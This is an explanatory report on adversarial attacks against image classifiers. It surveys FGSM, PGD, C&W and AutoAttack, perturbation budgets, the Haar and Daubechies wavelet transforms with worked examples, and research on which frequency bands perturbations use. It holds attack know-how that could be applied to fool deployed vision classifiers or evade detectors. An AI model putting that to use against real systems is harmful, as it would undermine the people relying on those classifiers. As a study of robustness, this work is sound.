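# Wavelet-based adversarial examples: fooling image classifiers by editing frequency bands

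## Adversarial examples and attacks on pixels

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In image classification, the input is a picture, and the model is typically a neural network that assigns the picture one label from a fixed list. The difference between the altered picture and the original is called the perturbation. Most attacks change pixel values directly. In a wavelet-based attack, the attacker applies the discrete wavelet transform, a reversible operation that splits an image into a coarse version and several bands of detail. The attacker then edits some of those bands and rebuilds the picture from the result. Wavelet-based attacks differ in this step, but their designers adopted the gradients, size limits and scoring of the older pixel attacks, so this section describes the pixel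 attacks first.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a barely altered version of the image that the network misclassified. In one demonstration, the network AlexNet labelled every photograph in a set "ostrich" after changes that averaged about 0.0065 per pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). This is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

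The effect depends on the direction of the change, not only its size. When Szegedy and colleagues added random noise strong enough to make handwritten digits hardly readable, the classifier still got about half of them right. Adversarial perturbations with roughly a sixteenth of the noise's spread reduced its accuracy to zero. Random noise is very unlikely to point in such a harmful direction.

### What the attacker wants and what the attacker can read

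Let x be an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, y its correct label, f the classifier and δ the perturbation. An untargeted attack succeeds if f(x + δ) ≠ y. A targeted attack succeeds only if f(x + δ) = t, where t is a wrong label chosen in advance. In both cases, δ must be small and x + δ must be a valid image.

Targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones, and their difficulty depends on the target label. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tried every wrong label on handwritten digits and found that the hardest needed a change about three times as large as the easiest.

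Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the model's parameters and therefore compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker gets at most the model's outputs. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) sorts black-box attacks by what the attacker gets: numerical scores for each label, only the final label, or no contact with the model. In the last case, the attacker builds adversarial examples on a different model, the surrogate, and hopes that they also work on the target.

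Adversarial examples made for one network also fool other networks surprisingly often, which is called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues made perturbations on a small digit network, and an even smaller network misclassified 20.3% of the perturbed images. Larger random noise caused the smaller network no errors.

The attack success rate is the share of images that the attack makes the model misclassify. Papers on defences usually report robust accuracy instead, the share that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Converting one to the other depends on whether the denominator includes images that the model misclassifies even without an attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a network to resist attack, and it classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly and 45.8% of attacked ones. Counting every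 error as a success for the attack gives a rate of 54.2%, but the network misclassified 12.7% of the images without any attack. Among the images it classified correctly before the attack, the attack succeeded on about 47.5%.

### Norms and budgets

Researchers usually measure the size of a perturbation with a norm, which is a single number. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, with each colour channel counted separately. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, or the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L0 norm is the number of altered pixels, regardless of how much each one changed.

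The budget, epsilon (ε), is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value. The most common choice is 8/255, which is eight brightness steps up or down in a standard image file.

The two main norms, L-infinity and L2, scale differently with image size. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 pixel values. If every value changes by the full L-infinity budget of 8/255, the L2 length of the perturbation is 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, and the same change to each gives an L2 length of about 12.2, seven times greater. An L2 figure is therefore hard to interpret without the image size.

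An L2 limit allows an attack to spread its change over many values or concentrate it on a few. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists an L2 length of 0.5, a common limit for 32×32 images, among the standard settings. A change of that length is little more than two brightness steps per value if it is spread evenly, but half the entire range if it is concentrated on a single value.

A larger budget makes an attack more successful but the change more visible, as *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes of a simple one-step gradient attack. Above a certain budget, the test is no longer meaningful. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. The attack used to get that figure must have been too weak, because an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square,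 and no classifier can get 70% of grey squares right.

### From one gradient step to many

The attacks in this family all use the loss L(x, y), which rises as the classifier's output for an image x moves away from the correct label y. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps them fixed and changes the image to raise it. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases.

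Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

FGSM changes every pixel value by exactly ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. It ignores the gradient's magnitude because it treats the loss as linear near x. If the loss were linear, its total increase would be the sum, over all pixel values, of gradient times change. With each change capped at ε, that sum is largest when every value changes by the full ε, however small its gradient. Under that assumption, FGSM is the best possible attack within the L-infinity constraint.

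Goodfellow and colleagues thought linearity explained the whole phenomenon. In a linear model with n inputs and an average weight of size m, a nudge of ε to each input can shift the output by ε·m·n. That shift grows with the number of pixels even though no single pixel moves further than ε. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, FGSM pushed a simple classifier to a 99.9% error rate. (That budget is eight times 8/255. Digits are nearly pure black and white, so people can still read them.)

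FGSM has held up better as a method than the explanation behind it, which assumes that networks behave almost linearly near an input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption by mapping the regions on which a network is exactly linear. Original images and their FGSM versions lay in different regions, and the network was less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones.

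If the loss bends, one long step can overshoot, and several short steps should do better. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the version of Mądry and colleagues, starts from a random point within the budget around x and repeats:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

Here α is a step size smaller than ε, and the attacker recomputes the gradient at each new point. Clipping keeps every pixel value within the budget, between x − ε and x + ε, and also between 0 and 1. Without the random start, the procedure is called iterative FGSM.

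The extra steps make PGD much more effective than FGSM. In *WaveTransform*, Anshumaan, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) attacked an undefended network with 94.38% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32 photographs in ten classes. At a budget of 0.03, just under 8/255, FGSM cut the network's accuracy to 46.27% and PGD cut it to 0.06%. The gap was narrower on the hardened network of Mądry and colleagues, which had 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

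Mądry and colleagues also started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses were tightly clustered with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do significantly better than PGD.

More steps can make an attack transfer less well. Wang and colleagues made adversarial examples on ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255 and tested them on other models. Iterative FGSM fooled ResNet-50 itself on 99.6% of images, but VGG-16 on only 36.5% and ViT, which has a quite different architecture, on only 7.5%. Single-step FGSM fooled ResNet-50 on only 49.2% of images, but VGG-16 on 54.6% and ViT on 11.9%. The extra steps seem to fit the perturbation to peculiarities of ResNet-50 that the other models don't share.

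Carlini and Wagner's attack (C&W) searches for the smallest perturbation that succeeds, rather than the most damaging one within a fixed size limit. It minimises the size of the perturbation plus a constant times a penalty that is zero or below exactly when the model outputs the chosen wrong label. It also searches for the smallest constant with which the attack still succeeds.

### What counts as a test now

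FGSM, PGD and C&W are now baselines and building blocks, but resisting one of them proves little. Defensive distillation reduced the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, until Carlini and Wagner broke it on 100% of images. Croce and Hein (2020) found in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that PGD can fail when a network is so confident that its gradient rounds to zero, which makes an overconfident network look robust.

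The standard test is now AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks built by Croce and Hein. It combines two self-tuning versions of PGD with FAB, which minimises the change needed to fool the classifier, and Square, a black-box attack. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, describe AutoAttack as the current standard tool of RobustBench, the reference leaderboard for robust models. Croce and Hein proposed it only as the minimum test for any new defence.

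RobustBench applies it at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and at 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's count keeps 75.28% accuracy, so it still misclassifies about a quarter of the test images. The best figure here for 2017 was 45.8%, and the real improvement since then is probably larger than the difference between the two figures, because the older one comes from PGD alone.

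### Visible to people, detectable by software

Papers in this field use "undetectable" loosely. Carlini and Wagner write that the required change can be "so small as to be undetectable", by which they mean undetectable to a person looking at the picture. Here, "visibility" refers only to whether a person can notice the change, and "detection" only to whether a program can flag the picture.

Whether people can see a perturbation doesn't determine whether software can detect it. In their most extreme example, Carlini and Wagner made an ImageNet classifier fail by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. People can't see that change, but software reads the exact values, so a detector that looks for odd statistical patterns in those bits might catch it. A change could also be obvious to any viewer and still pass a detector designed for another kind of perturbation. Bunzel lists detectors,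 which flag suspicious inputs before or alongside the classifier, as a separate defence from training a more robust model.

The L-infinity budget is a rough stand-in for visibility. Carlini and Wagner concede that no norm matches human perception perfectly, which is why some papers add image-quality measures. The budget also doesn't guarantee that an attack will escape detection, because it limits how much each pixel can change, while a detector may respond to the pattern of the changes.

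### Why an attacker might choose frequencies

Two perturbations can have the same L-infinity and L2 norms but very different frequencies. For example, one perturbation adds 8/255 to every pixel value in a 32×32 RGB image. Another adds 8/255 to every value on the black squares of a one-pixel chessboard and subtracts it on the white squares. Ignoring clipping to the valid pixel range, both have an L-infinity norm of 8/255 and an L2 norm of 1.74. The first is constant across the image, so it has the lowest possible frequency, while the second changes sign at every pixel, so it has the highest.

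People and classifiers weigh these frequencies differently. In *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) summarise earlier findings that most of the meaning of a natural image lies in its low frequencies, while convolutional networks, the usual kind of image classifier, tend to rely on high frequencies, which carry details such as texture and edges. If that is right, an attacker would do well to leave the coarse content alone and put all of the allowed change into fine detail.

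Their own experiment gives this some indirect support. They added noise to the high frequencies of images while working out which internal features of a network to attack, and the resulting adversarial examples succeeded more often against seven other models.

Fine detail may not always be the better target. Anshumaan and colleagues assume that networks use both texture and overall shape, so they attack low and high bands, separately and together. Which choice works best has to be tested, and the answer may depend on the goal, since the band that best fools the classifier may not be the one where changes are hardest for a person or a detector to notice.

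FGSM and PGD don't let the attacker choose which frequencies the perturbation contains. The sign of the gradient determines whether each pixel's value goes up or down, and the mix of frequencies follows from those changes. To control the mix, an attacker needs a way to split the image into frequency bands, change one band, and reconstruct the image without altering the others.

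## How the wavelet transform splits an image into bands

The discrete wavelet transform (DWT) splits an image into bands of numbers called coefficients, and the inverse transform (IDWT) turns them back into pixels. Most examples here use the oldest and simplest wavelet, which Alfréd Haar constructed in 1910, because its arithmetic is easy to do by hand.

### One row of pixels

Take a single row of pixel values. A filter replaces each value with a weighted sum of nearby values. A low-pass filter averages neighbours, so it keeps slow changes in brightness and smooths out fast ones. A high-pass filter takes differences between neighbours, so it keeps the fast changes. For two neighbouring pixels p and q, the Haar filters are:

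low = (p + q) / √2

high = (p − q) / √2

Running both filters along a row of n pixels would give about 2n numbers, so the transform keeps only every second output of each filter. This step is called downsampling. With Haar, pixels 1 and 2 give one low and one high value, pixels 3 and 4 give another pair, and the outputs for pixels 2 and 3 are dropped. *Wavelet Packets*, a page in the documentation of the Python library PyWavelets, uses the row 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 as an example. The low values are 2.12, 4.95, 7.78 and 10.61, and the high values are all −0.71 because each pixel is one less than its right-hand neighbour.

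Discarding half of each filter's output loses no information here, because p and q can be recovered as p = (low + high) / √2 and q = (low − high) / √2. Longer filters must be matched more carefully. *Voice Signal Processing for Machine Learning. The Case of Speaker Isolation* (2024) gives two conditions for perfect reconstruction: the two branches must add up to the original signal without distortion, and the false frequencies that downsampling creates, called aliases, must cancel.

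Li, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *WaveCNet*, write the general transform for a row x, with low-pass weights l and high-pass weights h, as:

lowₖ = Σⱼ l₍ⱼ₋₂ₖ₎ xⱼ

highₖ = Σⱼ h₍ⱼ₋₂ₖ₎ xⱼ

The 2k in the index does the downsampling, since the filter moves two pixels at a time. For an orthogonal wavelet such as Haar, the inverse uses the same weights:

xⱼ = Σₖ (l₍ⱼ₋₂ₖ₎ lowₖ + h₍ⱼ₋₂ₖ₎ highₖ)

### From rows and columns to four bands

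The transform applies a low-pass and a high-pass filter along one axis of the image and downsamples each result. It then does the same to both results along the other axis, which gives four sub-bands. LL is low-pass filtered along both axes and looks like a half-size copy of the image. LH and HL are low-pass filtered along one axis and high-pass filtered along the other, and HH is high-pass filtered along both.

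Matrices make this compact. Let x be one colour channel of an n×n image. The matrix L has n/2 rows and n columns, and each row contains the low-pass weights, shifted two places to the right of the row above. H does the same for the high-pass weights. Multiplying x by one of these matrices from the left filters down the columns, and multiplying by a transpose from the right filters along the rows. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity*, define the bands as:

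LL = L x Lᵀ

LH = H x Lᵀ

HL = L x Hᵀ

HH = H x Hᵀ

The transform splits an n×n channel into four bands, each n/2×n/2. A 32×32 channel becomes four 16×16 bands, which together contain 1,024 coefficients, the same as the number of pixels. The transform processes each channel of a colour image separately.

The inverse adds up one contribution from each band:

x = Lᵀ LL L + Hᵀ LH L + Lᵀ HL H + Hᵀ HH H

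This works because LᵀL + HᵀH is the identity matrix for an orthogonal wavelet. Substituting the definitions of the bands turns the right-hand side into (LᵀL + HᵀH) x (LᵀL + HᵀH), which is x.

The first term alone gives a full-size image without the finest detail. With the Haar wavelet, all four pixels in each 2×2 block are set to their average. Luo, Lin and colleagues compare these coarse versions of the original and altered images to measure how much an attack has changed the basic content.

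Authors disagree about which detail band to call LH. In this report, LH means H x Lᵀ, as defined above. Its high-pass filter runs down the columns, so it responds to differences between upper and lower pixels, as at a horizontal edge. Others use LH for L x Hᵀ, which responds to vertical edges. The names "horizontal" and "vertical" are ambiguous too. PyWavelets' *2D Forward and Inverse Discrete Wavelet Transform* treats the first axis of an array as horizontal, and warns that common plotting and image-processing packages treat the same axis as vertical. A result about LH in one paper may therefore apply to the band that another paper calls HL, and readers can only tell which band is meant by checking the formula or the code.

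### Four pixels worked by hand

Haar filters span only two pixels, so each 2×2 block of the image produces its own four coefficients, one per band. For a block with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the factors of 1/√2 from the two axes combine into 1/2. Take a block with 10 and 8 above 6 and 4:

LL = (a + b + c + d) / 2 = 14

LH = (a + b − c − d) / 2 = 4

HL = (a − b + c − d) / 2 = 2

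HH = (a − b − c + d) / 2 = 0

LL is twice the average brightness, which is 7. LH is positive because the top row is brighter than the bottom row, and HL is positive because the left column is brighter than the right. HH is zero because the block has no chessboard pattern.

The inverse uses the same pattern of signs. The top-left pixel is (14 + 4 + 2 + 0) / 2 = 10, and the top-right pixel is (14 + 4 − 2 − 0) / 2 = 8. Raising one coefficient by 2 before rebuilding gives these blocks:

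| Coefficient raised by 2 | New top row | New bottom row | Pattern of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LL | 11, 9 | 7, 5 | all four pixels brighter |
| LH | 11, 9 | 5, 3 | top brighter, bottom darker |
| HL | 11, 7 | 7, 3 | left brighter, right darker |
| HH | 11, 7 | 5, 5 | one diagonal brighter, the other darker |

Every edit moves all four pixels by 1, up or down. Only the edit to LL changes the average brightness of the block.

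### Energy and the pixel budget

The energy of a set of numbers is the sum of their squares. The four pixels have an energy of 100 + 64 + 36 + 16 = 216, and the four coefficients have 196 + 16 + 4 + 0 = 216. The two energies are equal for any image and any orthogonal wavelet. "Orthogonal" means that the patterns for any two different coefficients have a dot product of zero. For example, multiplying the LH pattern (+, +, −, −) by the HL pattern (+, −, +, −) entry by entry and adding the results gives zero. Dividing by √2 in each filter gives every pattern a length of one. Ariananda, Lakshmanan and Nikookar (2013), in *An Investigation of Wavelet Packet Transform for Spectrum Estimation*, derive this equality of energies as a version of Parseval's relation, the theorem that the Fourier transform preserves energy.

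The transform is also linear, so the coefficients of x + δ are the coefficients of x plus those of the perturbation δ. Together, these two properties mean that δ has the same L2 norm in pixels and in coefficients, so an attacker can apply an L2 limit directly to δ's coefficients.

The L-infinity budget on pixels doesn't convert as simply into a limit on coefficients. Changing a single Haar coefficient by t changes four pixels by t/2 each. If the attacker changes all four coefficients of a block by t, the changes can add up to 2t in one pixel and cancel in the other three. With a pixel budget of 8/255, an attacker who edits only one band can therefore change its coefficients by up to 16/255. An attacker who edits all four bands can change each coefficient by only 4/255 and be sure of staying within the budget, unless the attack checks the pixels after each rebuild.

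Clipping pixels to the valid range can also alter the bands. Suppose a block is pure white, with all four pixels at 255, and the attacker raises HH by 4. The inverse transform returns 257 and 253 in the top row and 253 and 257 in the bottom row. Clipping lowers both 257s to 255. If the block is transformed again, HH has risen by only 2 instead of 4, and LL, the coarse band that the attacker meant to leave alone, has fallen by 2. Rounding to whole brightness steps can cause smaller errors of the same kind.

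### Repeating the split

One split separates only the finest detail from everything else. Coarser detail can be separated by applying the transform again to LL, then to the new LL, and so on. PyWavelets' *Overview of multilevel wavelet decompositions* calls this the most common approach and names it after Stéphane Mallat.

After three levels, a 32×32 channel consists of three 16×16 detail bands, three 8×8 detail bands, three 4×4 detail bands and one 4×4 coarse band. Together they hold 1,024 values, the same number as the original channel. Each level works on a quarter as many values as the one before, so even a deep decomposition takes less than one and a third times as much computation as the first split. *Anisotropic multiresolution analyses for deepfake detection* (2022) states that the total computation grows linearly with the number of pixels.

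Coefficients at deeper levels affect larger areas. In the Haar transform, a third-level LL coefficient is the sum of the 64 pixels in an 8×8 block, divided by 8. Changing it by t changes each of the 64 pixels by t/8. The energy of the change is t² at any level, but it is spread over four pixels at the first level and 64 at the third.

Mallat's method does not split the detail bands further, on the assumption that most of the information in an image lies in the coarse band. This assumption is good at least for energy, since neighbouring pixels in natural images usually have similar values, which puts most of the energy at low frequencies. In the PyWavelets overview, many of the wavelet coefficients of a standard test photograph of a cameraman are close to zero. Li and colleagues also note that the high-frequency components of data have much smaller amplitudes than the low-frequency component.

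Part of this imbalance comes from brightness. In the block of 10, 8, 6 and 4, LL has 196 of the 216 units of energy, or 91%, but it represents only the average of the four pixels. The other 20 units contain all the variation within the block. Detail coefficients are also typically much smaller than coarse ones, so a change of the same size is a much larger fraction of their value. Adding 1 to the block's LL raises it by 7%, while adding 1 to its HL raises it by 50%, although both edits change the pixels by the same amount.

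### Wavelets with longer filters

Haar is the first member of a family that Ingrid Daubechies published in 1988. The member of order p has filters with 2p weights each. For p = 2, the low-pass weights are about 0.483, 0.837, 0.224 and −0.129. The high-pass weights are the same numbers in reverse order with every second sign flipped, which gives −0.129, −0.224, 0.837 and −0.483.

Longer filters cancel more kinds of smooth variation. A Daubechies wavelet of order p has p vanishing moments, which means that its high-pass filter gives zero on any polynomial of degree less than p. Haar, with p = 1, gives zero only where brightness is constant, which is why its high values on the row 1 to 8 were all −0.71. The filter for p = 2 also gives zero on a straight ramp, so its high values on that row would be zero except near the ends. On a photograph with gentle shading, a longer filter leaves fewer large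 detail coefficients.

*Voice Signal Processing for Machine Learning* points out that longer filters take more computing and that a sudden jump in the signal disturbs more of their coefficients. In an image, a first-level coefficient for p = 2 affects a 4×4 patch instead of Haar's 2×2 block, and neighbouring patches overlap. Filters longer than Haar also run past the edge of the image. By default, PyWavelets mirrors the pixels at the border, which produces slightly more coefficients than there were pixels. The deepfake paper mentions special boundary filters that keep the number the same.

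Biorthogonal wavelets use one pair of filters to split the image and a different pair to rebuild it. This allows the filters to be symmetric, unlike the longer Daubechies filters. The JPEG 2000 image format uses biorthogonal wavelets. Li and colleagues list the weights for several of these, which they call Cohen wavelets. In one of them, the low-pass filter for splitting has the weights 0.354, 0.707 and 0.354.

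Biorthogonal wavelets still allow perfect reconstruction, but they don't preserve energy exactly. The squares of those three weights add up to 0.75, where an orthogonal filter would give 1. The squared weights of the matching reconstruction filter add up to about 1.44, so changing one low-pass coefficient of a row by 1 produces a pixel change with an energy of about 1.44. An attacker who limits the L2 norm of the changes to biorthogonal coefficients therefore doesn't limit the L2 norm of the perturbation to the same value.

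A weakness of Haar is that its output depends on where the pairs begin. In the row 0, 0, 1, 1, the edge falls between two pairs, so both high values are zero and the edge is missing from the first-level detail. If the edge moves one pixel to the left, giving 0, 1, 1, 1, the first high value becomes −0.71. Longer filters soften this effect, but any transform that discards every second sample has it to some degree.

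### Fourier and block cosine transforms

The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of sine waves that run across the whole picture. It can separate frequencies much more finely than a few levels of wavelets. But no single coefficient says where in the image a detail lies, and changing one adds a wave to the entire picture. (For the pixels to remain real numbers, the attacker must also change the coefficient's mirror-image partner.)

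If a row of 1,024 pixels is zero everywhere except at one pixel, all 1,024 of its Fourier coefficients have the same nonzero magnitude. A Haar decomposition of that row, repeated until one coarse value remains, has only 11 nonzero coefficients: one detail coefficient at each of ten levels, plus the coarse value. An attacker can therefore add texture to a bird's feathers without changing the sky by editing a few wavelet coefficients near the feathers. Doing this with Fourier coefficients would require many waves that cancel over the sky.

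The discrete cosine transform (DCT), as used in ordinary JPEG, lies between the two. It cuts the image into blocks of 8×8 pixels and describes each block with 64 cosine patterns. Each coefficient is located only to the nearest block, and changing it changes pixels throughout that block but none outside it. If an attacker edits neighbouring blocks differently, the mismatch at the borders can appear as a grid of 8×8 squares, as in heavily compressed photographs.

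Some wavelets avoid these block artefacts, but Haar does not. Changing a third-level Haar LL coefficient brightens or darkens an 8×8 square with equally hard edges. With the usual scaling and aligned blocks, that coefficient equals the block's lowest-frequency DCT coefficient, since both are the sum of the 64 pixels divided by 8. Longer wavelet filters avoid the hard edges because they taper off and overlap their neighbours. Haar's advantage over the DCT is at the finest level, where changing one coefficient affects only a 2×2 block.

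Haar is also poor at separating frequencies. An ideal low-pass filter would remove everything in the upper half of the frequency range, but Haar's still passes about 38% of the amplitude of a wave at three quarters of the highest frequency. Some fine detail therefore ends up in LL, where downsampling makes it look coarser. Ariananda and colleagues, who needed to measure frequencies accurately in radio signals, used filters with 30 weights to separate them more sharply. Calling Haar sub-bands "frequency bands" is common and useful, but the bands overlap.

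### Wavelet packets and their order

Mallat's method splits the coarse band repeatedly but leaves the first-level detail bands, which cover the widest range of frequencies, unsplit. Wavelet packet decomposition splits the detail bands too. *Fréchet Wavelet Distance* (2023) compares the two transforms and stresses that both are lossless, with packets giving a finer view of the whole spectrum. The deepfake paper reasons that if the detail bands also contain useful information, there is no reason to stop at one split.

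Wavelet packets split each band of a row of pixels into two at every level, so three levels give eight bands. In an image, each band splits into four, so three levels give 64 bands, compared with ten under Mallat's method. A 32×32 channel still has 1,024 coefficients, divided into 64 bands of 4×4. The extra splits take more computation, but a user can choose to split only some of the bands.

Each band's label lists the filters that produced it, from the first split to the last, with "a" for the low-pass filter (approximation) and "d" for the high-pass filter (detail). PyWavelets splits the row 1 to 8 twice with Haar and gets aa = (5, 13), ad = (−2, −2), da = (−1, −1) and dd = (0, 0). The energy is 204 before and after. Setting ad to zero and rebuilding the row gives 2, 3, 2, 3, 6, 7, 6, 7. This keeps the average of each group of four and the step within each pair, but removes the slower rise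 across each group. Restoring the two ad values recovers the original row exactly.

Downsampling reverses the order of frequencies in the high branch, so more d's don't always mean a higher frequency, and ddd is not the highest band. The fastest possible pattern in a row of pixels is +1, −1, +1, −1. Keeping every second value gives +1, +1, +1, which doesn't vary. A pattern half as fast, +1, +1, −1, −1, becomes +1, −1, +1, −1, which is now the fastest possible. After the first high-pass filter and downsampling, the highest frequencies therefore look like the lowest ones, and the next low-pass filter keeps them.

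At the second level, the bands therefore run aa, ad, dd, da from low to high frequency. Every further high-pass step reverses the order again within its branch. *Conditionally Strongly Log-Concave Generative Models* (2023) describes the same effect by noting that the two filters successively swap their low-pass and high-pass roles because of the subsampling. At the third level, the order from low to high is:

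aaa, aad, add, ada, dda, ddd, dad, daa

According to its documentation, PyWavelets returns the third-level bands in this order when a user asks for them sorted by frequency. Its default "natural" order is aaa, aad, ada, add, daa, dad, dda, ddd. To build the sorted list, the source code takes the previous level's sorted list and puts "a" in front of each label, then adds the same previous-level list in reverse order with "d" in front of each label. The result is a Gray code, a sequence in which neighbouring labels differ in only one letter.

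Counting sign changes in the Haar patterns gives the same answer. The pattern for daa is + − + − + − + −, with seven sign changes, the most that eight pixels allow. The pattern for ddd is + − − + − + + −, with five. The pattern for dda is + − − + + − − +, with four.

In an image, the reversal happens separately along each axis. Both the reversal and the order of letters in the labels matter for any attack or analysis that selects packets by name. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*, use packets to analyse perturbations and put the newest letter first, so their band a splits into aa and da. Their daa is aad when read from the root, which is the second-lowest of the eight frequency bands, while daa in PyWavelets is the highest. They also call ddd the highest-frequency band, but it is sixth counting up from the lowest,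 whichever direction the label is read.

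## Which frequencies ordinary adversarial perturbations occupy

An attacker who can edit one frequency band at a time has to choose a band, and an obvious guide is which bands ordinary attacks such as FGSM and PGD change. Researchers have examined these attacks' perturbations with Fourier, cosine and wavelet transforms, and their findings seem to conflict. Some papers find the perturbations mostly at high frequencies, some report that low-frequency changes work very well, and some report that the answer depends on the dataset.

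The papers disagree in large part because they measure different things. Some measure the perturbation's energy in each band. Some compare that energy with the image's own energy in the same band, which makes high frequencies stand out because natural images have little energy there. Others measure how often a change limited to one band fools the classifier. Noise of equal strength at every frequency would be evenly spread on the first measure and highest in the top band on the second, but its low frequencies could still contribute most to fooling the classifier.

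### The evidence for high frequencies

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, used the Fourier transform to split CIFAR-10 images into a low-frequency and a high-frequency part. They show eight test images for which ResNet-18 labels the original and the high-frequency part correctly but the low-frequency part incorrectly. To a person, the low-frequency part looks almost identical to the original, and the high-frequency part is barely visible. Deleting the high frequencies from these images is therefore an adversarial perturbation. Any network that makes this error on an image can't be robust on it at a perturbation budget large enough to allow the deletion.

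The eight images illustrate the effect but don't show how common it is, and other results in the same paper count against it. A network trained only on the low-frequency parts of images classified 75.2% of ordinary test images correctly, while one trained only on the high-frequency parts got 10.0%, the same as guessing among ten classes. Wang, Wu and colleagues also smoothed the first-layer filters of an undefended network to make it respond less to fine detail. Under PGD with a budget of 0.03, its accuracy rose from 0.3% to only 8.6%, while its accuracy on clean images fell from 85.6% to 63.1%. Smoothing only dampens high frequencies, but it should have helped more if they were the network's only weakness.

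That paper is about what networks use. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN*, looked at the perturbations themselves. They attacked the network VGG-19 on 200 CIFAR-10 images with FGSM, PGD, C&W and SimBA, a black-box attack that tries random changes and keeps those that lower the model's confidence. For each DCT coefficient, they averaged this quantity over the images:

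relative change = |DCT(x_adv) − DCT(x)| / |DCT(x)|

All four attacks produced large values at middle and high frequencies and very small ones at low frequencies. But the formula divides by the clean image's coefficient, which is usually small at high frequencies, so noise with the same strength at every frequency would produce the same kind of map.

Wang, Yang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect high frequencies, but the argument is flawed. They correctly state that the absolute pixel changes must add up to at least the size of the change in the zero-frequency Fourier coefficient, which is the sum of all pixels. They conclude that an attacker who wants to keep pixel changes small should avoid changing low frequencies. But every Fourier coefficient is a sum of pixels multiplied by weights of magnitude 1, so the same limit applies to all of them, including those at the highest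 frequencies.

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues ran PGD on every image in a test set and averaged the Fourier spectra of the successful perturbations. For a normally trained network, the spectrum was about uniform. The perturbations were therefore high-frequency only compared with natural images, whose energy lies mostly at low frequencies. One section of the paper is titled "Adversarial examples are not strictly a high frequency phenomenon", but other papers often cite it, too, as evidence that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency.

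Yin and colleagues also tested sensitivity directly by adding one wave at a time to CIFAR-10 images, always with the same L2 norm. The ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. They also found that networks can learn from both low and high frequencies, so an attacker can corrupt useful information in both ranges. ImageNet classifiers that saw only images blurred to little more than blobs of colour still got over 30% right, and those that saw only nearly invisible fine detail got 50%. (The 10.0% above comes from a harder test, in which the network trained on fine detail had to classify unfiltered images.)

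Yin and colleagues also warn that a perturbation's spectrum depends on how the attacker constructs it, which matters for this whole literature. FGSM, for example, keeps only the sign of each gradient value. If the gradient along a row of pixels is a slow sine wave, taking signs turns it into a square wave that jumps between +ε and −ε. About 19% of the square wave's energy lies at three, five, seven and higher odd multiples of the original frequency, none of which were present in the gradient. Some of the high-frequency content that researchers measure may therefore come from the sign operation rather than from the network's sensitivity to high frequencies.

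### Low-frequency attacks and hardened networks

In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) ran the C&W attack using only low-frequency DCT coefficients to build the perturbation. The resulting perturbations were nearly as small as the smallest an unrestricted attack could find, until the permitted range became so narrow that the attack began to fail. The researchers concluded that adversarial examples are much denser at low frequencies. The experiment shows that good low-frequency perturbations exist, but ordinary attacks may still find perturbations at other frequencies.

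A restricted search might also work well simply because it has fewer numbers to choose. To distinguish the two explanations, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, compared perturbations restricted to equal-sized sets of low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies. They used a version of iterative FGSM with momentum, which carries part of each step's gradient over to the next. Before every gradient calculation, they transformed the perturbation with the DCT, deleted the coefficients outside the chosen set and transformed it back. One setting kept 128×128 coefficients on 299×299 ImageNet pictures, or about 18% of the total.

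The low-frequency attack beat the other three restricted attacks in every setting, so the smaller search space can't explain its success. Compared with the unrestricted attack, it was weaker against an undefended network but usually stronger against defended ones, and much stronger when they also filtered or transformed the input first. One such defence was a trained denoiser that had won a 2017 competition, but the low-frequency attack fooled its classifier as often with the denoiser as without it.

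The classifier behind those defences had been adversarially trained, meaning that it was trained on adversarial examples. Sharma and colleagues infer that this training removed much of the weakness at other frequencies but left the low-frequency weakness nearly intact. On this account, the restricted attack works because it avoids wasting changes on frequencies the defence already covers, not because of anything special about low frequencies in networks generally.

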